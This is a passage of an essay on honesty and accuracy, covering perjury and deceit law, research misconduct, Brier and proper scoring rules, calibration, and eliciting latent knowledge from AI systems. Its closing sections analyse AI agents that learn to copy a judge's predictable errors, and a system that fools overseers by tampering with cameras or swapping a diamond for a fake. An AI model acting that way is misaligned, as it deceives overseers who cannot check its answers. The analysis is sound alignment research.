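Other evidence suggests that perjury requires a false statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2014) summarises section 1621 as outlawing "material false statements", although the word "false" does not appear in the section. Section 13 of the English Act prevents a court from convicting on the word of a single witness "as to the falsity of any statement alleged to be false", so Parliament seems to have expected prosecutors to allege falsity. But both countries have related offences that do require it. Section 1623 of the American code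 covers anyone who knowingly makes a "false material declaration" in court, and the English Act has a separate offence for some unsworn testimony that applies only if the statement is false. Legislators evidently knew how to require falsity when they wanted to, though both offences date from the 1970s or later and so are weak evidence of what the earlier drafters meant. The literal reading, which does not require falsity, fits the words better, but a prosecutor would rarely have reason to rely on it.

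### Deceit and negligent misstatement

The English law of deceit allows people to sue for losses that a dishonest statement caused them. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had issued a prospectus saying the company had the right to use steam power. This required the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors assumed they would get, but the Board largely refused. The company failed, and a shareholder sued. The House of Lords found for the directors because they had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true. Stating an honest belief held on poor grounds is not fraud, though the poor grounds may be evidence that the speaker did not really hold the belief.

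Herschell added that he would find no honest belief if a speaker had shut his eyes to the facts or deliberately avoided inquiring. He might therefore have found Clifford's shipowner fraudulent, but only by denying that the owner was sincere. Clifford thought the owner was sincere and still guilty. Parliament soon judged the decision too lenient to directors, and in 1890 it made them liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

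Most careless speakers remained fairly safe from liability until *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference. The client went out of business and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that a speaker can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on her skill and judgment, even if she is honest and they have no contract. The agency still lost, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility". Lord Reid explained that a person who realises someone is relying on him can decline to answer, answer with a warning that he has not looked into the matter, or simply answer. If he simply answers, he accepts some responsibility for taking care.

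### Honest error in research

American rules for research funded by the Public Health Service define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude "honest error or differences of opinion". Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the act must also depart significantly from accepted practice and be committed "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines "recklessly" as with indifference to a *known* risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A scientist who never thinks to check her spreadsheet may be careless without being reckless in this sense.

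The regulations do not define honest error. The government had proposed a definition, according to the Federal Register (2024), but a comparison of the proposed and final rules by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) shows that the final version omits it. The Office of Research Integrity's non-binding guidance for investigators, *Honest Error* (2025), recommends checking whether the problem happened once or forms a pattern and, if there are many errors, whether most of them changed the data to fit the hypothesis.

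That test is sensible because random errors should sometimes hurt the hypothesis, but it can't by itself distinguish fraud from wishful thinking. A scientist who rechecks only disappointing results will leave mostly errors that favor her hypothesis, even if she never knowingly alters a number. She is much like the shipowner. Her university can still act against her carelessness under its own rules, because the federal regulations don't limit how institutions handle conduct outside the federal definition of misconduct.

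| Rule | Belief | Care | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury (section 1621; Perjury Act, section 1) | speaker must not believe the statement | irrelevant | no requirement of falsity in the wording |
| Deceit (*Derry v Peek*) | speaker must lack an honest belief | relevant only as evidence of belief | statement must be false |
| Negligent misstatement (*Hedley Byrne*) | honest belief is no defence | speaker must have failed to take reasonable care | statement must be wrong or misleading |
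| Research misconduct (42 CFR Part 93) | honest error is excluded | ordinary carelessness is not enough | a true hypothesis does not excuse invented data |

These rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. The rules on deceit and negligent misstatement compensate people for losses, and a true statement rarely causes the kind of loss they cover. Perjury is an offence against the court, which has an interest in witnesses saying what they believe even when nobody suffers. Clifford would blame the shipowner even if his vessel had arrived safely, but none of these rules would apply to him in that case, because he was sincere and his passengers lost nothing.

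### Correcting a mistake

If the clerk learns that the train has moved while the traveller is still in sight, she should tell him, even though her original answer was honest and careful. He is still relying on that answer, and it would be dishonest for her to keep quiet and let him act on something she now knows to be false.

English contract law has a similar principle. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor who was selling his practice told the buyers that it brought in £2,000 a year, which was true. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed the contract most of his patients had gone. The Court of Appeal allowed the buyers to withdraw because he had not told them. Like the clerk's answer, his statement was reasonable when he made it, but the facts changed while someone was relying on it.

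Perjury law encourages even liars to correct themselves. Under section 1623 of the United States Code, a witness who admits in the same proceeding that her statement was false can escape prosecution under that section if the statement has not yet substantially affected the proceeding, or if it has not become obvious that the lie will be exposed. An honest witness doesn't need this protection. The same section gives her a defence if she contradicts herself under oath but believed each statement when she made it, so she can change her testimony without pretending she was right the first time.

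In research, correcting a mistake can also be evidence that it was honest. The Office of Research Integrity advises institutions to consider whether a scientist took reasonable steps to correct the data. A correction is better evidence of honesty if she made it before anyone accused her, because a scientist caught committing fraud also has good reason to correct the data.

How far a speaker must go to correct a mistake depends on what is at stake and whether she can still reach the people who relied on her. The clerk need not track down a traveller who caught his train anyway. A shipowner who discovers rotten timber in his yard the day after the ship sails should telegraph its next port. But a duty that begins only when a speaker discovers her mistake gives her a reason to avoid discovering it, which the shipowner would have found easy to do. McGinn's description of Accuracy therefore includes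 staying ready for counter-evidence after forming a belief. For the clerk, that means listening to the announcements even after she has answered.

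## Honest and accurate statements of probability

The clerk's answer was false because the train left from platform 7. It is less clear what could make a probability false. If a weather forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and it stays dry, she can point out that she allowed for a dry day. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask the same question about a forecast of 25% followed by rain. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, answer that one day's weather can't disprove a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, but a long record can. If she said "70%" on hundreds of days and it rained on only a third of them, her forecasts were inaccurate.

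A single forecast can be dishonest. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is almost certain but says 70% because the organisers of a village fair have begged her not to frighten people away. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, distinguishes this kind of fault from inaccuracy. He calls a forecast *consistent* if it matches the forecaster's own judgment, and measures its *quality* by how well it matches the weather. By the standard of consistency, a forecaster who is 70% confident of rain shouldn't flatly announce that it will rain. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's remark that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency".

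Brooks and Doswell (1996) summarised Murphy's scheme in their own assessment of weather forecasts, but they could not evaluate consistency. Any assessment based only on records of forecasts and weather has this problem, because the records do not include what the forecasters thought.

### Four readings of "70%"

Whether a probability statement is sincere or correct depends on what it means, and philosophers have proposed several readings.

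| "70% chance of rain" | Sincere if | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| reports the speaker's credence | she believes that her credence is 0.7 | her credence is 0.7 |
| expresses her credence | her credence is 0.7 | neither true nor false, only more or less accurate |
| states what the evidence supports | she believes that the evidence supports rain to degree 0.7 | the evidence does support it to that degree |
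| states an objective chance | she believes that the chance is 0.7 | the chance is 0.7 |

The first reading fits some sentences well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" as a typical report of a credence. But this reading makes it too easy for a weather forecast to be correct. If one forecaster says 70% and another says 30%, both may be describing their own confidence correctly, even though they seem to disagree about the weather.

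On the second reading, the forecaster expresses her confidence without making a claim about it, much as Michael expressed his liking for cherries by saying "Cherries, yummy." The two forecasters then disagree because their attitudes conflict. Neither forecast is true or false, but if it rains, the forecaster who said 70% will have been closer to the outcome.

The third reading treats the forecast as a claim about evidence. Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), attributed a view of this kind to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes thought that, given what a person already knows, one degree of belief is objectively right and any other is wrong. On this reading, a dry day doesn't count against the forecast if the evidence favoured rain. But there is no agreed way to work out the right number, and two competent forecasters may look at the same charts and say 60% and 70%.

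Objective chances are easiest to believe in for things like coins and dice. *De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a tradition, going back to Hume, that denies chances are part of the world and treats them as projections of our beliefs. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked this idea out mathematically, but most philosophers have not accepted it. Even if chances exist, weather events may not have chances between 0 and 1. If the present state of the atmosphere settles whether it will rain tomorrow, the chance of rain is already 0 or 1, and every forecast of 70% is false on the fourth reading.

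Whether a speaker is honest can also depend on the reading. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of trick coin in equal numbers. One kind has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and the other a 0.8 chance. A woman who can't tell them apart picks one and says "70% chance of heads". Her credence is 0.7, halfway between the two chances, so she is sincere on the first two readings. Her evidence supports that number too. But if she meant the coin's objective chance, she has said something she knows is false.

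The third reading seems the most natural for a public weather forecast, because listeners usually want to know what the evidence supports. But a careful forecaster's credence will match her evidence, so she will give the same number on any of the first three readings. It is therefore enough here to call a probability report sincere if it matches the speaker's credence, and to measure its accuracy by how close it comes to what happens.

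### A score that rewards sincerity

Glenn Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, was worried that scoring forecasters would make them dishonest. A forecaster who knows how he will be marked may forecast whatever will get the best mark, which Brier called "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score intended to remove the temptation. For a single event, it is

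(x − q)²

where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score.)

To see why this encourages sincerity, suppose that the forecaster's credence in rain is p and she reports q.

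1. By her own estimate, she will lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Her expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².
2. Multiplied out, this is q² − 2pq + p.
3. Since (q − p)² is q² − 2pq + p², her expected loss equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change p(1 − p), which comes from her own uncertainty. But she can make (q − p)² zero by reporting her credence, p, and any other report makes it larger.

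Another scoring rule uses the absolute error of a forecast as the loss, so a 70% forecast of rain has a loss of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. If a forecaster's credence is p and she states q, her expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The table compares the two scores for a forecaster whose credence is 0.7.

| She reports | Expected loss, squared error | Expected loss, plain error |
|---|---|---|
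| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain score, she does best by claiming to be certain, as does anyone whose credence is above one half, while anyone below that does best by reporting 0. Squaring the error removes this incentive because it penalizes large errors disproportionately. Compared with an honest report, a report of 1 lowers her squared error by 0.09 if it rains but raises it by 0.51 if it doesn't.

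A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their actual credence, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected loss. The Brier score is strictly proper, as are many others, including the logarithmic score. The loss under the logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who was certain and wrong therefore has an infinite loss, which some people think is too harsh.

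A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to be sincere only if she cares about her expected score. The forecaster who is worried about the village fair may accept a slightly worse score and give an insincere forecast. If only the best forecaster of the month wins a prize, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky.

### When the insincere report is more accurate

The calculation used the forecaster's own credence, so it shows that sincerity minimises her expected loss by her own estimate, but not that her sincere report will be accurate. Suppose she has misread the charts, and the objective chance of rain is 0.4 although her credence is 0.7. Putting 0.4 in place of p gives her true expected loss. If she sincerely reports 0.7, it is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If she says 0.4 to please the organisers of the fair, it is 0.24.

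This resembles the spiteful clerk's lie about platform 7, which turned out to be true. The forecaster has no reason to expect her insincerity to help, since by her own estimate the expected loss is 0.30 for a report of 0.4 and 0.21 for a report of 0.7. Although the insincere report of 0.4 has the lower expected loss given the actual chance of rain, it will do worse on any day when it rains, with a loss of 0.36 instead of 0.09. Someone who doesn't believe in objective chances can make the same comparison over 100 similar days, on 40 of which it rains. The average loss will be 0.33 for reports of 0.7 and 0.24 for reports of 0.4.

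### Calibration and information

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance, on 20% of the days to which she gives 20%, and so on. Some forecasters come close. Foster and Hart reproduce figures from the American website FiveThirtyEight, which by June 2019 had given a 10% chance to 107,962 outcomes, of which 9% happened. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier published, it rained only about half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more. Those forecasts were too high, but they may have been sincere, since an overconfident forecaster can leave the same record as one who exaggerates on purpose.

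Perfectly calibrated forecasts can differ in how useful they are. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Alice says 50% every day. Beth says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. She says 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Beth's forecasts are much more useful for deciding when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score reflects this difference. Alice loses 0.25 every day, while Beth loses 0.01 on 90 days and 0.81 on the other ten, an average of 0.09.

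Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the score into a calibration error and a *refinement* score, which measures how mixed the weather was on days with the same forecast. They trace this split to work by Frederick Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1972. In 1973 Murphy divided the second part again, giving

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate these, sort the days into groups with the same forecast.

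- The calibration error is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its frequency of rain, averaged over all the days.
- Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency of rain and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It is high if the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.
- Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall frequency of rain. It depends on the weather and is the same for every forecaster.

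Two more forecasters show that the parts can vary independently. Carol sorts the days exactly as Beth does but says 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%. Dora always knows whether it will rain, but she is timid and says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
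| Beth | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Carol | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Dora | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Dora is the worst calibrated of the four but has the best score. If her credences are really 1 and 0, she is also the least sincere, assuming the others report their credences. A listener who kept a record would soon notice that it always rains when Dora says 75% and never when she says 25%, and could then correct her forecasts. Foster and Hart proved that a listener can make such corrections as he goes along, by replacing each forecast with the past frequency of rain on days when the forecaster said the same thing. In the long run this removes the calibration error from Dora's score. No correction to Alice's forecasts, however, would tell the listener which days will be wet.

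These results don't depend much on the Brier score's use of squared errors. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the split into calibration and refinement works for every proper scoring rule, and that a method which guarantees good calibration under the Brier score also does so under every bounded proper rule, which excludes the logarithmic score. Refinement depends more on the choice of rule, because the forecaster who is better at sorting the days under one proper rule may be worse under another.

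In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce gives an example of what could go wrong if people made calibration their only aim. A man has strong evidence for two statements and gives each a credence of 0.9, and he gives two others 0.5. Then he learns that exactly two of the four are true. It would be sensible to stay confident of the first two and lower his credence in the others. But he could guarantee perfect calibration by ignoring his evidence and giving all four a credence of 0.5.

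### Calibration without knowing about the weather

Alice had to know that it rains on half the days, but in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster chooses a method and Nature chooses the weather. If the method is predictable, Nature can keep her from being calibrated by sending rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. She can prevent this by choosing her forecasts partly at random, so that Nature may know the odds of each forecast but not which one she will pick.

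Foster and Hart explain the method as a kind of hedging, in which new errors tend to offset old ones. Suppose that it has rained on more than 30% of the days when the forecaster said 30%, and on fewer than 40% of the days when she said 40%. Today she picks one of these two forecasts at random. Rain makes her record worse if she picked 30% and better if she picked 40%, and a dry day does the reverse. If she chooses the odds of each pick correctly, the expected improvement and the expected damage almost cancel out, whether or not it rains. Her accumulated errors then grow much more slowly than the number of days, so her average error shrinks. She can get as close to perfect calibration as she likes by using more finely spaced forecasts.

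Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster is repairing her past record rather than predicting. She would also be insincere on all four readings. When she says 30%, the number comes from a random choice, and she doesn't have to believe that her credence, the evidence or the chances make it the right number to give. So good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster is honest or knows anything about the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise.

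Calibration is still useful to people who rely on forecasts. In one of Foster and Hart's examples, a traveller lands in an unfamiliar city. If he knows that the city's forecasters are calibrated, he can decide to unpack his umbrella whenever they give more than a 70% chance of rain. A more cautious traveller can use 20% as his threshold. Neither needs to study the forecasters first to learn what their numbers mean.

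### Joyce's argument for coherent credences

A person may sincerely report that she is 60% confident it will rain and 20% confident it won't. Her credences are *incoherent*, meaning they break the laws of probability. It will either rain or not, so her credences should add up to 1, but they add up to only 0.8. The traditional objection to such credences is that someone could offer her a set of bets on which she is sure to lose money. Joyce wanted an argument that didn't depend on money, because a belief can be bad for your finances without being a bad representation of the world.

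Joyce starts from the idea that a credence is more like an estimate than a guess. A guess that a baseball player will get two hits is equally wrong whether he gets three or ten, but an estimate of two is more accurate if he gets three. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The closer the credence is to that value, the more accurate it is.

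The incoherent person can then improve her accuracy without learning anything about the weather. She only has to add half of the missing 0.2 to each credence. These are her average squared errors:

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The coherent pair is more accurate either way. Joyce proves that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work shows that coherent credences never have this defect if the measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper. Someone who cares about accuracy therefore seems to have a good reason to be coherent.

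The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. If we use the plain size of the errors instead of their squares, the two pairs tie, with average errors of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. Joyce rules out such measures by setting six conditions that any reasonable measure must meet. Maher objects in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of these conditions are implausible, and that the argument fails without them. But the plain measure has the odd consequence that a person with a credence of 0.7 would have to expect to be more accurate if she were certain, even though her evidence doesn't justify certainty.

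Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that the pursuit of accuracy can conflict with respect for the evidence. Suppose a woman knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credence is 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. If she keeps 0.7 for heads and lowers her credence in tails, she will be less accurate under the Brier score if the coin lands tails. To be more accurate whichever way the coin lands, she would have to change her credence in heads, the one credence that clearly fits her evidence.

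A defender of Joyce could reply that her evidence about heads is also evidence about tails, which must have a chance of 0.3. Given these chances, the credences 0.7 and 0.3 have an expected average error of 0.21, compared with 0.255 for her current credences. That seems the right change for her to make, even though it would leave her less accurate if the coin landed tails. But this reply relies on the known chances as well as on Joyce's argument. She can learn from his argument that something is wrong with her credences, but she needs her evidence to work out which one to change.

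## When honest answers are also true answers

A traveller who knows that the clerk is honest can rely on her to say what she believes, but he also needs her to be right if he is to find his train. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) worked out when an honest answer must also be true. They write about AI systems but explain the idea with football referees, and most of the reasoning applies to people too.

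They describe each situation with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables are facts about the world, decisions and rewards. An arrow into a decision represents information that the decision-maker has. For a referee who relies on his linesmen to tell him whether a player was offside, part of the diagram is

offside or not → linesmen's report → referee's call

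The report is *observable* for this referee, while the player's position is *latent*, meaning he has no direct access to it. A variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it was latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

Friedl and colleagues draw one diagram of how the world works and another of how the agent, the person or system that answers, thinks it works. They then define two properties of an answer y to a question about a variable Y:

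- Truthful: the value of Y really is y.
- Honest: on the agent's own model, and given what it has observed, no other value of Y is more probable than y.

"Truthful" here means correct, as it does in other AI papers. "Honest" is close to sincere, with the agent's best guess taking the place of its belief. (They treat the agent's model as its beliefs, and leave open what it takes for an AI system to have any.)

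### Two referees who are honestly wrong

A referee trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. They report that a player is offside and he gives offside, but this is one of their rare mistakes. If he thought beforehand that the player was as likely to be offside as not, the report raised his confidence in the offside to 0.99, so his call was honest even though it was wrong.

The referee's best guess also depends on how common he thinks offside is. Suppose that only one attack in 200 is offside and that the linesmen misjudge 1% of offside attacks and 1% of onside ones. In 20,000 attacks, they will correctly report 99 of the 100 offsides and wrongly report 199 others. Only about a third of their offside reports will be right, so a referee who knew this and had nothing else to go on would honestly call "onside" even when they reported offside.

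Another referee believes that his linesmen have taken bribes and report whatever helps their favourite team. In fact they are honest and never make mistakes. A player scores from an onside position, and the linesmen report that he was onside, but the referee ignores them and rules the goal offside. On his model, he can learn nothing from their report about where the player was, so he must have had some other reason for his call. Perhaps he had glimpsed the move and thought offside 60% likely. If so, he honestly gave his best guess and was wrong.

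The trusting referee had an accurate model of the world but lacked information. A video replay would have helped him, but nobody else in his position could have done better. The suspicious referee's problem was a bad model, since he already had all the information he needed. More reports from the same linesmen wouldn't help, because he would discount those too.

A mistaken referee may or may not be to blame, whether he lacked information or had a bad model. The suspicious referee had a bad model, but a clever forger could have given him excellent evidence of a bribe. A referee who lacks information may lack it because he couldn't be bothered to look at the screen. Clifford's shipowner had both problems and was responsible for both. These differences don't affect whether an agent is honest, because the definition of honesty doesn't require the agent's model to be supported.

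### Enough information and enough capability

Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent with neither problem will be correct whenever it is honest. Their theorem has two main conditions.

The agent must be *in a position to correctly guess* the answer. They show that this amounts to being in a position to know, which means that only one answer can be true given what the agent observes. The trusting referee is not in this position, because a report from linesmen who are right 99% of the time leaves both answers possible.

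The agent must also be capable enough to do nearly as well as possible at its task even when conditions change. One example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions from a station's instruments. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a system that has only learned to repeat the readings will report no wind even when it is windy. A capable system, told about the fault, would estimate the wind from the other instruments or from how windy the place usually is. To adapt like this, it has to know how the weather affects the instruments.

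The proof then goes as follows.

1. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the co-authors, had already shown that an agent which performs almost perfectly under all such changes must have an almost accurate causal model of its environment.
2. Since the agent is in a position to guess correctly, an accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1, given what the agent observes.
3. The agent's own model is close to the accurate one, so it gives the true answer a probability close to 1.
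4. Once that probability is above one half, no other answer can be more probable. The honest answer is then the true one.

The theorem also has technical restrictions. It applies to almost all environments, and the agent's answer must not change the situation it will be rewarded for. Predicting that a bank will fail, for example, could violate this condition by starting a run on the bank. The best way to answer must also depend on what the world is like. Otherwise, an agent could do well without learning anything about the world.

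The clerk doesn't meet the information condition, because a current timetable doesn't rule out a late change of platform. But a weaker result still holds: if a speaker's model is accurate, honesty makes their answers as accurate as their information allows. If the clerk's model is accurate and the timetable is right 499 times in 500, her honest answers will be too, and no other way of using the timetable would do better. For most speakers, this weaker result is the more useful one.

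### What survives without the assumptions

The definitions also assume that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes, that the questioner is asking for the agent's best guess, and that both share the same set of variables.

People make mistakes about what they observe. A referee with perfect linesmen and a perfect model will still be wrong if he sees a lowered flag as a raised one. The definition of honesty still works if "what he has observed" means what he seems to see. The flag's actual position is then latent, and his misreading counts as a lack of information. But his honest answer is guaranteed to be true only if what he seems to see determines the answer, which is less often the case.

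The assumption about best guesses causes more trouble. Friedl and colleagues recognise that a question might instead ask what the agent believes outright, how confident it is, or, for a quantity, what value it expects on average. These can lead to very different answers. In Quillien's *Experimenting With Guesses* (2025), five horses are about to race, with win probabilities of 40%, 38%, 18%, 3% and 1%. The honest answer to "Which horse will win?" is the favourite, Ajax, although that answer is more likely to be false than true. Someone who flatly asserted that Ajax would win would be claiming more than she believed.

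Best guesses can also conflict. The honest answer to "Will Ajax win?" is "no", since he has a 60% chance of losing. The same agent therefore honestly names Ajax as the winner and honestly denies that he will win. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) concerns this sort of conflict between "which" questions and yes-or-no questions. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that guessers trade accuracy against informativeness. This would explain why "Ajax, Benji or Cody", which names the three likeliest winners, is also a reasonable guess. It is less informative than "Ajax" but has a 96% chance of being true. The definition doesn't allow such an answer, because an answer has to be a single value.

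These difficulties mostly disappear where the theorem applies. If the agent's information settles the answer and its model is good, it will give the true answer a probability near 1. It will then believe that answer by any reasonable threshold, though a 95% threshold may require a better model than a 50% threshold. The confidence it reports will also be near 1, and any expected value it reports will be close to the true value.

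The assumption about shared variables is the hardest to give up. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. People think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, whereas the system's model might record only what is at each point in space. This case is easy to translate, since someone could search the points for the diamond. But a question may be about something that has no counterpart in the system's model, and Friedl and colleagues admit that it is unclear what an honest answer would then be. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 study, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning to map between people's model and the system's as the core difficulty.

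Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some variables in one model are certain to have a translation in another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variables account for everything that connects the observables. If the value of Alice's variable can be worked out from either observable alone, she can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's. Without further assumptions about Bob, this is the only case in which she can be sure, because he might have used one of the observables as his hidden variable.

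Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict a distant one. So if Bob were an AI system that predicted the gas as well as Alice did, his model would have to contain the temperature in some form, even if he had no name for it. A question about temperature would then have an honest answer. The result is less useful for a fact that leaves evidence in only one place, and it doesn't show how to make a system use the translation when it answers.

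### Rewarding true answers

Nobody can directly check whether a referee's call matches his best guess, but suppose an infallible video official reviews every call after the match and awards one point for each correct one. If the referee thinks the probability of offside is p, he expects p points for calling offside and 1 − p for calling onside. He maximizes his expected score by choosing the answer he thinks is more probable, which is the honest one. Rewarding correct calls therefore encourages honest ones, even though an honest call may turn out to be wrong. Proper scoring rules similarly encourage people to report their probabilities honestly.

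This works only if all mistakes cost the same, as Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves. Suppose that the referee loses three points for wrongly disallowing a goal and one for wrongly allowing it. If he is 60% sure the scorer was offside, disallowing the goal has an expected cost of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, and allowing it costs only 0.6. He does better by calling "onside", which he thinks is probably false. (In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues cite a proof that no scoring rule can elicit the most probable value. Gneiting explains that this proof concerns continuous quantities, and Heinrich-Mertsching (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, confirms that a simple right-or-wrong score works for counts.)

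Real judges also make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on whether the agent can predict them. Suppose a judge marks the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and marks 10 of them incorrectly. One agent knows every correct answer and gives it. The other gives whichever answer it expects the judge to mark as right.

| The judge's errors | Points for the honest agent | Points for the agent that predicts the judge |
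|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 |
| 10, unpredictable | 90 | 90 |
| 10, predictable | 90 | 100 |

If the judge's errors are unpredictable, the judge is still more likely to accept the true answer than any other, so both agents give the same answers. If the errors are predictable, answering honestly loses 10 points. Robert, the student in Stokke's story, lost marks this way when he wrote that rats give birth to rats. To get the marks, a student who knew what the examiners believed would have written that wet dirt generates rats.

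Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent fully capable of earning the reward will be dishonest. It will be what they call an *evaluation simulator*, which answers as the judge would. So the capability that makes an honest agent correct works against honesty here. A weak system may miss a pattern in the judge's errors and keep telling the truth, but a stronger one would find the pattern and use it.

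### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, raised this problem in December 2021 with their diamond example. They imagined a system that controls a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera would show if it carried out a given plan, and it chooses a plan whose predicted result looks good to people. Some plans that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera would look just as good.

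A system that predicts what a camera will show after someone tampers with it must in some way represent the tampering. Its developers would like to ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a system to answer such questions honestly, even when people can't check the answers.

The obvious method is to train the system on simple cases, where people can see what happened, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. This may work because the system already has to work out what is going on, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that into words. Christiano and colleagues call a system that does so a *direct translator*. But the training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person who saw the video would conclude. The two get identical scores if people label every training case correctly, but the simulator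 scores better if people make any mistakes, because it copies them.

### A judge who is perfect only during training

Friedl and colleagues based their impossibility theorem on this last possibility. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some in situations that training doesn't cover. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of ordinary computer programs as working or faulty but be fooled by programs written to hide their faults. An agent could have learned either to say whether a program works or to say what the engineer would think. An agent with either goal would give the same answers in training and get a perfect score, but the two would give different answers about the deceptive programs. If the training method doesn't favor either of two agents that perform equally well, it may produce the one that simulates the engineer.

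With the earlier numbers, both agents would earn 100 points in training. If the judge were wrong about 10 of the next 100 questions, the honest agent would answer all 100 correctly and the simulator only 90. The developers wouldn't notice the simulator's mistakes, because they would be wrong about the same 10 questions.

The theorem shows that a certain kind of training can't *guarantee* an honest agent. Despite its name, it doesn't rule out training one, and it gives no estimate of how likely the simulator is. The result also depends heavily on the training method being "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If someone could show that a method strongly favours direct translators, the result would not apply to it. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour them and argued that the ones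 they considered were not enough.

The developers could also use the system's internal workings, not just its answers. The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, and two agents that behave identically may still work differently inside. If researchers could find where a network represents the tampering, they could check its answers against that representation. Friedl and colleagues suggest this kind of research but offer no solution.

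Another approach is to vary the judge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under many levels of oversight, from weak to strong, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This may well help, because the model sees evidence that better judges reward different answers. But the model still has to extend that pattern correctly. If the best judge in training made no mistakes there, a model that had learned to satisfy that judge would get the same scores as one that had learned to tell the truth.

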